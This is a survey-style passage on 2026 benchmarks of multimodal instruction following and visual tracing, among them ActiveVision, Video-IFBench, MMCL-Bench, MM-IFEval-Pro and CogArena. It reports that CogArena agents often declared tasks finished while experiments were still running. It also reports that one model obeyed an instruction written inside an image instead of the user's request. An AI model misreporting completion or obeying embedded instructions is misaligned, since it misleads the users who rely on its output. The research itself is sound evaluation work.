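Models that answer without reasoning still do badly. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested seven small open models on text versions of psychological tasks, having them choose directly among the allowed answers. In card sorting, they were right 25% to 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best of them, Nox, scored 99% on a short-term memory test, so good recall of recent items was not enough to find and keep a changing rule.

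### Turning the strategy into an instruction

In card-sorting tests, a good strategy is to keep a rule while it works and change it after a failure. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested models with a prompt that stated this strategy. The models acted as agents, completing tasks by calling software tools. They had three interchangeable groups of scheduling tools, but only one group was reliable at a time, and the reliable group changed without notice. The test used text and had no human comparison.

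Ye's main measure is the chance that, if one call were picked at random from each stretch after a change, all the picked calls would go to the reliable group. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.14. It still completed between 69% and 100% of its tasks, depending on the sequence of changes, because it usually called the reliable tools along with the others.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had most recently worked and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. The instruction had little effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which went from 0.25 to 0.32, or on MiMo-V2.5, which went from 0.13 to 0.15. When the reliable group had not worked before, MiMo left it out entirely on 44% of turns with the new instruction, compared with 34% without the instruction.

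## Tracing and comparing step by step in the ActiveVision test

In card sorting, o4-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast kept to a rule when they received the cards as text but often failed to when they received pictures. Written descriptions also helped GPT-4o with iWISDM's location rules. In both tests a sentence can replace the picture, because only a few properties of each card or object matter. But describing which plug belongs to which socket in a tangle of cables requires tracing the cables first.

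Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, built a test called ActiveVision entirely from pictures that are hard to put into words. It has 17 tasks with five items each, where an item is one picture with its question and correct answer. The tasks form three families:

- Scanning tasks ask for a count of things spread across the picture, such as separate patches of grassland in an aerial photo.
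- Tracing tasks require following a rope, a chain of arrows or a maze path from one point to the next.
- Comparing tasks ask which shapes or patterns in different parts of the picture match, or where two panels differ.

Zhang and colleagues call the skill behind all three "active observation", which means returning to the picture during reasoning to form and check hypotheses. People do this by moving their eyes. A model receives the picture once, as a fixed set of visual tokens. It can still shift the weight it gives to different tokens as it writes, so it could in principle do something similar.

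### From a random curve to a photograph

For each item, a program draws random curves, dots or regions and computes the answer from their exact coordinates. GPT-image-2, OpenAI's image generator, then redraws the diagram as a photorealistic image. Coloured regions become fields, arrows become stones linked by footprints, and tangled loops become ropes lying on driftwood. The models receive only the redrawn image and the question.

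The redrawing could make an item's stored answer wrong, for instance by merging two ropes at a crossing. The human results limit how often this can have happened. Three people gave 255 answers, and only ten differed from the answer key, so all three can have disagreed with the key on at most three items.

The pictures are hard to summarise because objects lie at arbitrary positions, outlines are random shapes without names, and lines have dozens of bends. Even 20 scattered dots have 190 pairwise relations. *Active Vision Benchmark*, a design note released with the ActiveVision items, gives the example of a curve that winds through many coloured zones. A model that first made a list of every border crossing to reason from would already have done the task.

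A glance at the start of an arrow chain and the possible endpoints might suggest a likely route, so the note also calls for decoys and detours that make that route wrong. Correct answers should vary enough that guessing the most common one gains little. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the questions without the pictures, it got 2 of 85 right.

### Following a rope past its labels

One tracing task shows a tangled rope with a green "S" at one end and labelled points along it. The instruction is to follow the rope from the "S" to the other end and list the labels in order.

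Suppose the labels along the rope are K, D, M, A, T and F. Between D and M, the rope passes under the stretch that runs from T to F. Someone tracing it with a finger passes K and D, continues straight under the crossing and reaches M. A model that switches to the upper strand at the crossing misses M, A and T and answers "K, D, F".

That answer scores zero, and so does "K, D, M, A, F, T", because Zhang and colleagues accept only an exact match. Their accuracy figures therefore include no partial credit. The instruction is much simpler than an iWISDM rule because it has no conditions or alternative branches. It only requires repeatedly following the rope to the next label and noting it.

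### Scores in July 2026

The table shows how many items each model solved at its highest reasoning setting, without tools, and how many the three people solved on average.

| | Scanning (25) | Tracing (25) | Comparing (35) | All (85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23.7 | 25 | 33 | 81.7 (96.1%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 (10.6%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 (8.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 (5.9%) |
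| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 (4.7%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 (3.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 (2.4%) |

People took about 34 seconds per item and made no tracing errors in 75 attempts. The six models together solved 5 of 150 tracing items, four of them arrow chains and one a maze. None solved an item that required an ordered list, such as those in the rope task.

The ranking of the models is uncertain with so few items. The 95% Wilson interval is about 6% to 19% for GPT-5.5 and 1% to 10% for Claude Fable 5, and the difference between them is within sampling error. The gap between models and people is far too large to be explained by sampling error, but three people are too few to show how widely human scores vary.

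More written reasoning hardly helped. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-5.5 solved 2 of 85 items (2.4%), the same number it had solved without pictures. At the highest setting it solved nine, at nearly a hundred times the cost per item. A gain of seven items is at the edge of what chance alone could produce, and Zhang and colleagues treat the differences between settings as sampling noise. Claude Fable 5 was no more accurate at its highest setting than at its lowest, though it cost 31 times as much per item.

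This is the opposite of the card-sorting result, where written reasoning took Claude 3.5 Sonnet from almost no completed rules to about the human level. The model can easily write down a card's colour, shape and number and then reason from them. The course of a rope is hard to describe in words, so writing more gives the model more room to reason but not the facts it needs.

### Traces that fail at the first step

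Zhang and colleagues pooled 18 runs of their models at different effort settings and looked at how far each attempt got in the three tasks that require an ordered list. With five items per task, that makes 270 attempts. None was entirely correct, and most went wrong within the first two steps.

Small independent errors would produce a different pattern. Under the compounding formula, a model that was right 90% of the time at each step would have 81% of its lists error-free after two steps and 53% after six, the length of the shortest correct list. More than half of its failures on six-step lists would come after the second step.

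If all 270 lists had six steps, accuracy per step would have to be below about 47% for none of them to be right. If they all had ten steps, the limit would be about 64%. Both figures are rough, because the 18 runs used the same 15 pictures and their errors may not be independent. But both are too low for a model that traces well and occasionally slips.

If errors accumulated slowly, a user could reduce them by cutting a long wire into short sections and having the model trace each one separately. This would help much less if the model is likely to get the first step of each section wrong.

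Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lose their frame of reference at the beginning. But a high error rate at every step could also make the number of fully correct lists fall sharply early on. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking how often the models got the next step right after a correct first step. The scoring method may also overstate the failures, because a model that missed K but then listed D, M, A, T and F correctly would count as having failed at step one, although it had followed nearly all of the rope.

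### Low counts and missed differences

On the eight counting tasks that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the models undercounted by more as the true number rose. The researchers favour the explanation that the models scanned only part of each crowded picture. The same pattern would also appear if the models barely used the picture and settled on a typical number, since a typical number falls further short the more there is to count.

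In two comparing tasks, the model must identify which cells or segments differ between two panels. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-5.5 missed 73% of the differences and raised false alarms in 21% of cases where nothing differed. At its three highest effort settings, it almost always answered that there were no differences, so it missed every real one and raised no false alarms. The extra reasoning made it more cautious about reporting differences but no better at finding them.

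Zhang and colleagues describe "same" as a safe default for a model that cannot resolve the comparison. The measure d′, used earlier for the n-back tests, supports the claim that the models cannot resolve it, because a model that could see the differences but answered cautiously would still have a high d′. GPT-5.5's figures without reasoning give a d′ of only about 0.2. Claude Fable 5 reached about 0.8 in its best run, in which it found 23% of the differences, but only about 0.2 at its highest setting. Caution hides how little the models can distinguish, but it isn't the main cause of the misses.

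### Half the items solved with code

The researchers then gave the same items to three coding agents, which could write and run image-processing programs and look at the results. The agents scored considerably higher.

| | Items solved (of 85) | Tracing items solved (of 25) | Minutes per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 43 (50.6%) | 10 | 13.9 | $7.63 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 32 (37.6%) | 1 | 12.5 | $2.74 |
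| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 21 (24.7%) | 3 | 14.7 | $4.23 |

The agents did best on comparing tasks, solving between 43% and 66% of items. A program can cut out a template shape, lay it over each candidate and measure the overlap. The design note called for tasks that a program could not solve this way, so the comparing tasks only partly met that aim. On tracing, only the Fable 5 agent made much progress, and no agent solved any item that required counting the separate loops in a tangle.

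One failed item illustrates the problem, because Codex chose a suitable method and did the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong counts. The picture showed a network of strands joined by beads on cobblestones, and the question was how many areas the strands enclosed. Codex used Euler's formula, which gives the number of enclosed areas in a connected network without crossings as strands minus junctions plus one. The network had 77 strands and 68 junctions, so the correct answer was 10. The program failed to separate some of the network from cracks in the stone and counted 67 strands and 56 junctions, which gave 12.

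In other items, the agents failed to notice obvious mistakes by their own programs. One program treated a shaded hedge as a corridor and drew a route straight through it. Another switched to a different strand at a crossing and stopped before the end. Each agent submitted its route despite having an image of it. Relying on such an agent to check its own work would therefore give a user little protection against such mistakes.

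Lost image detail may contribute to the failures, but the agents' results suggest it is unlikely to be the whole problem. Software may shrink an image or blur fine detail before it reaches the model, and the model would then fail however carefully it reasoned. But the agents could enlarge any part of the picture, and they viewed images between 18 and 26 times per item on average. Codex still solved only one tracing item.

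### Whether these are failures to follow instructions

ActiveVision probably measures visual perception more than instruction adherence. Its instructions are short, and three people followed them almost without error. The agents' programs were suited to the questions, which suggests that the models understood what to do. Claude Fable 5 solved 43 items with code but only three without it. The questions were the same, so misreading them can explain few of the 40 additional failures without code. Most of these look like what Dai and colleagues call perceptual failures.

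When a model fails at this task, a user who asks which terminal a wire leads to gets the name of the wrong terminal, in the requested format. Nothing in the reply shows that the model didn't follow the wire as instructed. If reliability means doing what was asked, the failure counts regardless of its cause.

The "none" answers are the hardest to classify because two different failures can produce them. A model may compare two panels carefully and find nothing, in which case it has followed the instruction badly. Or it may answer "none" because it can't make the comparison, which replaces the instruction with a simpler rule, much like the rule drift in the n-back tests. Replying that it couldn't tell would at least have warned the user.

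Zhang and colleagues could add simpler control items that ask for only the first label after the "S" or show a rope that never crosses itself. A model that failed these would have trouble locating the rope, while one that passed them but failed on the tangle would have trouble keeping its place along the rope. Without such controls, ActiveVision is much stronger evidence about which visual tasks models will get wrong than about whether they misread or disregard instructions.

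### The same weakness in BabyVision

In January, *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had found similar weaknesses in multimodal models, using 388 questions modelled on children's puzzles and tests of visual development. Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%.

The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school. Three-year-olds averaged about 40%, Gemini 3 Pro about 45% and six-year-olds about 65%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.

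Results on line and path tasks varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on one kind of line-tracing question, although there were only nine of these. It scored 13.2% on another kind, where people scored 89.5%, and 30.0% on mazes, where people scored 95.0%.

Gemini gave written reasoning with one of its wrong answers. The task was to follow lines from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described following the cup's line left, down, along the bottom and up to the green bin, but the line led to the blue one. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to switching to another line at a crossing. The reasoning suggests that Gemini was trying to follow the instruction, although written reasoning is not always an accurate record of how a model reached its answer.

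They argue that models translate pictures into language before reasoning and lose whatever language can't express. A training experiment fits this view. After reinforcement learning on 1,400 similar examples, a Qwen model with eight billion parameters improved from 13.1% to 17.9% overall, but its score on tracking questions fell from 10.8% to 9.6%, a loss of about one question. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training mainly encouraged longer and better-organised written reasoning, which helps little with following a line.

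### Models released since July

The ActiveVision scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and scores on visual tests have risen quickly in 2026. In January, the best open model scored 22.2% on BabyVision. In August, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published a score of 65.7% for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, and 85.6% when it could run code. Its predecessor of the same size, Qwen3.6-27B, had scored 28.9% without code.

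Some of that improvement must be in tracking, at least with code. Tracking makes up 83 of BabyVision's 388 questions, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 78.6%. To reach 85.6%, Qwen3.8-27B must have solved at least about a third of them. Without code, the model could have earned its whole score on other kinds of question.

Progress has been even faster on some interactive tests. When The Decoder reported on BabyVision, AI systems were scoring zero on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score as 99.9%. The July ActiveVision scores may no longer describe the best models either. A retest should add new pictures from ActiveVision's generator to the 85 published items, because developers can train on published items.

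Other tests of newer models still find visual errors. In one example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (8 October 2026), models see a painted landscape with a traveller and two dogs and must say which side of the frame the traveller entered from. Tracing the path back leads to the bottom edge, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered "the lower-left side" on each of three attempts. That answer is close to correct, and a single item chosen as an illustration can't show how common such errors are.

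Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), published on 6 November, covers 161 tasks about scientific images and lets models use code and image tools. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, answering 103 of the tasks (64%) correctly on all three attempts. Longer inspection did not reliably improve scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% against 59%). The tasks require interpreting scientific evidence, so errors may come from misunderstanding the science as well as from misreading the images.

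The newest models do far better on much easier material. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, launched on 24 November, has 544 elementary text and image prompts about skills such as counting, comparing and following directions. They come in groups of four, each with an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score for answering correctly every time, at 92.4%.

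## Instructions that branch on a video and procedures taught from pictures

ActiveVision pairs difficult pictures with short instructions. Other 2026 tests attach longer instructions to ordinary videos, manuals and photographs, and some of these instructions contain if-then-else rules like those in iWISDM. *Video-IFBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has about 1,500 instructions for more than 700 public videos, each ten seconds to ten minutes long.

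### Four kinds of instruction

- **Single** instructions set one task with up to 15 requirements. One example concerns a museum video. The model must describe the scenes in the first 45 seconds, leave out anything outdoors, name no colours, and answer in a numbered list of exactly three scenes with start and end times.
- **Multiple** instructions set two or more tasks, mostly with no more than three requirements. For a video about making candle holders, the model must summarise the craft, narrate the hand movements in the first 16 seconds, name a tool, describe where some lace goes and count the finished holders. It must do so in under 150 words, without mentioning whether any candle is lit.
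- **Selection** instructions attach a different task to each of several conditions. An invented example is: "If the man pours oil, list the objects on the table. If he pours water, describe his clothes in one sentence. Otherwise, say how the video ends." If he pours water, the model should describe his clothes and do nothing else.
- **Nested** instructions arrange the conditions in a tree. The model might have to establish whether the man pours water, then whether a woman enters before he stirs, and only then reach the task. One tree in the paper is 15 levels deep.

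The conditions come from timestamped facts that a model extracted from each video. A model can turn a true fact such as "he pours water" into a false condition by changing a detail ("he pours oil") or by negating the fact ("he does not pour water"). Doing both produces a true condition ("he does not pour oil"). Every path through the finished instruction except one contains a false condition, so exactly one task is correct. People then checked the facts, conditions and instructions.

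A judge model checks whether the answer addresses the correct task. If it doesn't, the answer scores zero, however well written. Otherwise, the judge model uses a yes-or-no checklist for the remaining requirements, while ordinary programs check lengths, formats and keywords. The partial score gives each answer equal weight, however many requirements its instruction had.

Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, the judge failed one model's answer to the museum instruction because it counted "golden burial mask" and "gold object" as naming colours, but gold could equally be the material.

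### What choosing a branch costs

| | Gemini-3-Pro, partial | Gemini-3-Pro, strict | Qwen3.5-397B, partial | Qwen3.5-397B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 79.6% | 52.3% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| Multiple | 88.6% | 58.8% | 86.0% | 52.8% |
| Selection | 68.5% | 59.2% | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Nested | 53.7% | 46.0% | 33.0% | 28.2% |
| Overall | 76.5% | 54.5% | 69.6% | 46.1% |

Gemini-3-Pro did best of the more than 20 models tested. Qwen3.5-397B, with written reasoning, did best among the open models. Newer models have since replaced Gemini-3-Pro.

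The strict scores are a poor guide to what makes an instruction hard, because the four kinds of instruction differ in how many requirements they have. The scores also depend on which model judges the answers. When a smaller Qwen model judged the same answers, Gemini-3-Pro's strict score rose from 52.3% to 64.1% on single instructions but fell from 58.8% to 53.3% on multiple ones, which reversed their order.

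A better comparison uses only the judge's first decision, whether the answer addresses the correct task or tasks. On single and multiple instructions, Gemini-3-Pro passed this check 95.6% of the time with one to four tasks and 96.3% of the time with nine or more. On nested instructions, it passed 64.6% of the time with trees of two to four levels and 55.6% with trees of eight to 14. Adding tasks therefore did not measurably lower its pass rate, but having to find a single task at the end of even a shallow tree lowered it by about 30 points.

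Most of Gemini's failures on nested instructions also came from choosing the wrong path. If its overall pass rate on this check is between 55.6% and 64.6%, then between two-thirds and four-fifths of the answers that failed the strict standard did the wrong task. Such answers score zero on both measures, which is why the partial and strict scores are so close in the nested row.

Written reasoning helped Qwen3.5-397B most with instructions that branch. It raised the model's partial score from 24.3% to 52.1% on selection instructions, but only from 83.2% to 86.0% on multiple instructions. With reasoning, the largest InternVL3.5 model gained less than five points on selection instructions and lost about two on nested ones.

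GPT-5.4 had partial scores of only 21.1% on selection and 12.1% on nested instructions, but it may have lacked the necessary evidence. Liu and colleagues could give it only 50 frames per video, while Gemini received one per second. In a ten-minute video, 50 frames means one every 12 seconds, so a brief event that determines which branch is correct can fall between frames.

A similar test supports this explanation. *VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) used videos shorter than two minutes and gave every model one frame every two seconds. Under these conditions, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52.0% of 306 instructions, and Gemini-3-Pro did so in 52.9%. Their partial scores were also almost equal, at about 87%. About three-quarters of each model's failed answers broke just one requirement.

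### More branches, and branches in a different order

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of branches while keeping the correct one the same. Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly 66.7% of the time with two branches and 56.5% with four. The researchers conclude that models become less reliable when they have more conditions to compare, but guessing also succeeds less often with more branches. A model that worked out the right branch in a third of cases and otherwise guessed would score 66.7% with two branches and 50% with four. Gemini-3-Flash's score fell by less than that, so the drop doesn't show that extra conditions made the choice harder.

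The order of the branches had a clearer effect. Qwen3.5-397B, with written reasoning, chose correctly 76.5% of the time when the right branch came first and 52.9% when it came third. Liu and colleagues suspect a bias towards the first branch. The same pattern would appear if the model checked the conditions in order and stopped at the first one that seemed true, because each false condition before the right one adds a chance of error. If it wrongly accepted each false condition 17% of the time, its success rate would fall from 76.5% to about 53% when the right branch came third.

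Xu and colleagues gave models 26 two-way choices, each shown twice with the options in opposite orders. Gemini-3-Pro chose correctly both times on 21 of them, GPT-5.4 on 17, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B on only four. A model that always took the first option would get each choice right exactly once, but Qwen3-VL-8B got 15 wrong both times, so a preference for one position can't explain most of its errors.

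Additional requirements also lowered scores, though by less than they would have if errors were independent. Gemini-3-Pro's strict score on single instructions was 62.7% with one to four requirements and 46.9% with nine or more. Even if every instruction in the easier group had four requirements, the compounding formula would give at most 35% with nine. The model's errors may be concentrated in certain videos, or the longer instructions may contain more of the easy requirements. Models met format requirements considerably more often than requirements about what happens in the video, and did especially badly at locating the moment when something changed.

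### Learning a procedure from a manual

In Video-IFBench, the text contains the whole procedure and the video determines which part applies. In *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the model also has to learn the procedure from pictures. Each of the 102 tasks pairs teaching material, such as a manual, diagram or video, with a new case. The model may have to apply the rules of an altered board game, follow an assembly manual, or infer from labelled examples how to classify leaves.

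One task in the procedural category shows a manual and a half-built object with a chassis and gears. The model has to find the page that matches the object, work out which step the builder has finished, and identify the parts for the current one. GPT-5.4, with written reasoning, found the right region of the manual and chose the correct group of parts, but it failed because it did not clearly separate the finished step from the current one, in which the builder assembles the front gears. The IKEA test described earlier poses the same difficulty.

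The answer earns credit for the parts in the partial score but nothing in the strict score. Such near misses are common:

| | Strict, all 102 tasks | Partial, all tasks | Strict, procedural tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 26.5% | 76.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-6-Plus | 20.6% | 67.6% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.6% | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.7% | 64.1% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.7% | 67.6% | 12.5% |
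| GPT-5.4 | 14.7% | 59.9% | 9.4% |

The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. GPT-5.4 with reasoning solved 27 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 20, but their 95% Wilson intervals (about 19% to 36% and 13% to 28%) overlap widely. The percentages for procedural tasks are consistent with a total of 32 such tasks, so Claude's lead there would be only two tasks.

The partial scores also overstate how much the models learned. On 24 of the tasks, Chen and colleagues removed the teaching material and left only the new case. GPT-5.4 with reasoning then solved none of the tasks but still met 41.4% of the requirements, compared with 79.3% when it had the material. A model can therefore earn much of a 60% or 70% partial score without knowing the rule. The model solved none of the tasks partly because the researchers had already revised or dropped synthetic tasks that a model could solve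 without the teaching material.

### Missed steps and wrong updates

The same 24 tasks show how much of the difficulty lies in reading the pictures. GPT-5.4 with reasoning solved 37.5% of them in their original form, 62.5% when Chen and colleagues added a written description of the new case, and 75% when they also put the teaching material in writing. But they chose tasks that they could put into words without loss, which would rule out most assembly manuals, and they also tidied up the material as they rewrote it.

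For the manuals, telling the model which page to look at raised its partial score from 59.0% to 70.5%, but it still solved no task completely. Giving it a cropped view of the relevant content instead produced a strict score of 12.5% and a partial score of 63.8%. So finding the page is an obstacle, but a model that has the right page may still misread the state of the object or choose the wrong next step.

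Chen and colleagues sorted the failures into four types, and one failure could belong to several:

- **Extracting visual evidence:** the model looks in the right place but misreads a colour, a count or a position.
- **Anchoring:** it uses the wrong page, frame or region. On procedural tasks, this affected 32% of the failures of GPT-5.4 with reasoning, while on the other two kinds of task it affected none.
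- **Reasoning:** it finds the evidence but applies the rule wrongly. In a chain of gears with one broken part, for example, the model must stop the motion at the break and update every gear after it. One wrong update can spoil an otherwise correct answer.
- **Constructing the response:** it works out most of the answer but leaves out an exception or a required detail.

These percentages are rough because a model assigned the labels from the written answers and the judge's comments, without access to the pictures. People reviewed only some of the labels.

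In one reasoning failure, Claude Opus 4.6 clearly did not follow an instruction. The teaching material describes a variant of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in which a player may have two unpromoted pawns in a column but not three. Standard shogi forbids two, and the model rejected a legal move because it applied the standard rule. This resembles the rule drift in the n-back tests, except that here the model substituted a familiar rule rather than a simpler one.

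### Requirements that a model can meet without looking

A test can include a picture and still mainly measure how well a model follows written instructions about format. He et al. give an example from an earlier benchmark, MM-IFEval. The prompt asks the model to imagine being the photographer who took a picture and explain why, in the style of a journal entry with a title, bulleted lists and exactly three paragraphs. When the researchers withheld the picture, the model wrote about a quiet moment in busy city streets. The printed answer lacks the bulleted lists but still meets the requirements for title, style and number of paragraphs.

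Their own benchmark, VC-IFEval, has 300 items with requirements that depend on the picture, such as describing only the objects in its upper right. Each model answers every item twice, with the same text but only once with the picture. GPT-4o checks whether the answer given with the picture meets the requirements. It then compares the two answers and decides whether the picture influenced the first. The final score is the average of the two results:

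score = (share of requirements met + share of answers influenced by the picture) / 2

Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 67.3%. This score is hard to interpret because it combines the share of requirements the model met with the share of pictures that influenced it. A model that met 35% of the requirements and was influenced by every picture would score about the same as one with 67% on both measures. Reporting the two measures separately would be more informative.

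The comparison can expose a model that ignores the picture, but only the other half of the score tests whether the answer is true. According to the printed prompt, GPT-4o judges the picture's influence from the two texts alone, without assuming that it can see the picture, and looks for details that plausibly come from an image. A model that invents a red car when given a picture, but mentions no car without one, could therefore pass. In a check on training data, people agreed with 92% of GPT-4o's comparisons. They also confirmed 90% of the violations it had flagged, but this check did not measure how many it missed.

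### Text in the picture that competes with the request

*MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test of 1,279 items in Chinese and English and replaces the judge model with programs. The programs make scoring consistent, and each language has its own versions to handle differences such as counting words in English and characters in Chinese. But most of the requirements they can check concern format, such as the number of sentences, the use of a keyword or the inclusion of a table, and a model can meet these without using the visual input.

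One item requires a humorous social media post about the busy supermarket in a picture, with exactly four sentences of limited length. The instruction mentions that the supermarket is busy, so a model could pass without seeing the picture. A program that counts sentences would also accept a post about an empty supermarket. Some items depend more on the image, including those that require the coordinates of an object.

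The main addition is a set of items in which text in the picture competes with the user's request. The user asks the model to read out the text, which is itself an instruction. In one example, the text is a request to classify a restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral. The correct response is to copy out the whole request, including the review, but Qwen3-VL-8B replied "Negative". It had evidently read the picture but followed the instruction in it instead of the user's.

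A program scores these items by counting the single-character changes needed to turn the reply into the text in the picture. The reply passes if that number, scaled by length, is below 0.1. A model can't pass without using the picture, because it has to reproduce the text almost exactly.

In Xiao and colleagues' results, including these items lowered InternVL3.5-8B's average score from 70.5% to 64.6%, raised MiniCPM-V 4.5's from 73.4% to 76.8%, and barely changed Qwen3.5-35B's (74.6% and 74.5%). Models earn credit for each requirement they meet, so these averages are closer to partial scores than strict ones. The averages also mix two kinds of item, so they don't show how often each model followed the picture. All the models tested were relatively small open ones, so the results are weak evidence about larger commercial models.

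### No human scores

Video-IFBench, MMCL-Bench, VC-IFEval and MM-IFEval-Pro all lack a human baseline, which Chen and colleagues list among the limitations of MMCL-Bench. Annotators checked the items in Video-IFBench, and He and colleagues had people check their training data and their judge, but none of the four papers reports people taking the test. The results therefore show that models often fail to do everything an instruction requires, but not whether people do better.

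People would probably lose points too, since Duncan's experiments showed that they often neglect rules they have just learned. Someone who had to answer five questions about a video in under 150 words, or follow a tree of conditions 15 levels deep, could easily miss something. People might do much better than models at matching a half-built object to a manual, but this is a guess, since no one has measured it.

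Human scores would also help identify faulty items, as they did for ActiveVision. MMCL-Bench has no such check. Even GPT-5.4, running as an agent that could recheck the pictures, solved only 31.4% of the tasks. Some of the tasks it failed may be ambiguous, or have requirements that a careful person would also miss.

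## Taking part in online psychology experiments through a browser

In Video-IFBench and MMCL-Bench, a model receives the whole task at once and gives one answer. A participant in an online psychology experiment instead reads the instructions on an opening screen and must follow them on every later screen until the experiment ends. In *CogArena*, published in October 2026, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues tested how well AI agents do this.

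Fernandez and colleagues wanted to know how closely agents behave like people, partly because researchers fear that agents are already posing as participants in paid online studies. Their ten experiments come from published studies and have between 16 and 200 trials each. Participants judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting, recall word pairs, sort genuine emails from phishing attempts, gamble on marbles, or decide whom a driverless car should spare. The agents work in an ordinary web browser and get instruction screens, practice trials and pictures like those shown to online participants.

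### One experiment, screen by screen

CogArena's *Try It Yourself*, a page that lets visitors take the experiments, describes a test of picture memory. After the instructions, participants see 50 computer-generated patterns for 2.5 seconds each, then do arithmetic for half a minute. They then see 100 test pictures, half of them from the first set, and have four seconds to judge each one "old" or "new".

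An agent takes the same test through Browser-Use, software that sends screenshots to a model and carries out the model's commands in a browser. Each screenshot comes with a text list of the page elements the model can click or type into, and the model can reply with up to five actions, such as pressing a key.

CogArena also has an instruction file for agents, the *Agent Skill*, which explains that the screen may normally go blank between trials. An agent that reloads the page because it looks broken loses all its answers so far. The experiment is over only when a completion screen appears, but the agent can end the run at any point by declaring the task finished.

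### Three scores and a program that guesses

The completion score is the share of five checks that a session passes:

- The server received data.
- The agent completed at least 80% of the expected trials.
- Fewer than 20% of trials timed out.
- The responses were valid.
- The experiment reached its end.

Fernandez and colleagues switched off the response deadlines for agents, so no trial could time out. An agent that gives valid answers but stops halfway therefore fails only two checks and scores 0.6.

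The accuracy score compares the agent with the people who took part in the original study. For each measure, such as the share of correct answers, the score is Φ((*x* − *μ*)/*σ*), where *x* is the agent's result, *μ* and *σ* are the human mean and standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below the value in brackets. If people averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, an agent with 70% would score 0.16, one with 80% would score 0.5, and one with 90% would score 0.84.

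The third score covers 39 behavioural patterns that researchers have found in people, such as judging the dots more accurately when more of them move together. A pattern scores one point if it is statistically significant in the expected direction, half a point if it points that way without being significant, and nothing otherwise. The score is a weighted average over the patterns that the session produced enough data to test.

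For comparison, the researchers ran a program that used no language model and pressed a random valid key on every trial. It completed all 100 sessions, so its completion score was 1.0. Its accuracy score was 0.159 and its pattern score was 0.184.

### Most sessions ended too early

The researchers ran four low-cost models ten times each on every task, for a total of 400 sessions. Only 167 sessions (42%) passed all five completion checks. The average completion score was much higher, at 0.750, because it gives credit for partly completed sessions.

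Of the other 233 sessions, 191 ended because the agent declared the task finished while the experiment was still running. Thirty reached the 30-minute limit, and one used up its 500 steps. Browser-Use stopped the remaining 11 after ten failed actions in a row. More time would therefore have helped few of the failed sessions.

The models differed greatly in how much usable data they produced. Fernandez and colleagues call a session measurable if it has enough data to test at least half of the task's patterns, by weight. The overall score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and is weighted 15% for completion, 35% for accuracy and 50% for patterns.

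| | Measurable sessions (of 100) | Overall score, all sessions | Overall score, measurable sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76 | 44.2 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 63 | 36.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41 | 26.4 | 48.3 |
| Random keys | 100 | 31.3 | 31.3 |

Across all sessions, Qwen scored below the program that presses keys at random. In its measurable sessions it did about as well as Kimi and GPT-5.4 nano, so its low overall score comes mostly from sessions where it stopped.

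The phishing task suggests where agents stopped. It has ten emails without feedback, 40 with feedback and a final ten without. All ten GPT-5.4 nano sessions and all ten Qwen sessions had enough answers to test whether the model could tell phishing emails from genuine ones. But only two of the GPT-5.4 nano sessions and none of the Qwen sessions could be used to compare the last ten emails with the first ten. Most of the other sessions probably ended before the final ten emails or early in them.

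Across the measurable sessions, the mean accuracy score was 0.345, above the random program's 0.159 but below an average participant's 0.5. Accuracy differed greatly between tasks. The agents distinguished phishing from genuine emails better than chance in 36 of 40 sessions, but in the picture-memory task they did not recognize the old pictures better than chance in any of the 25 sessions with enough data.

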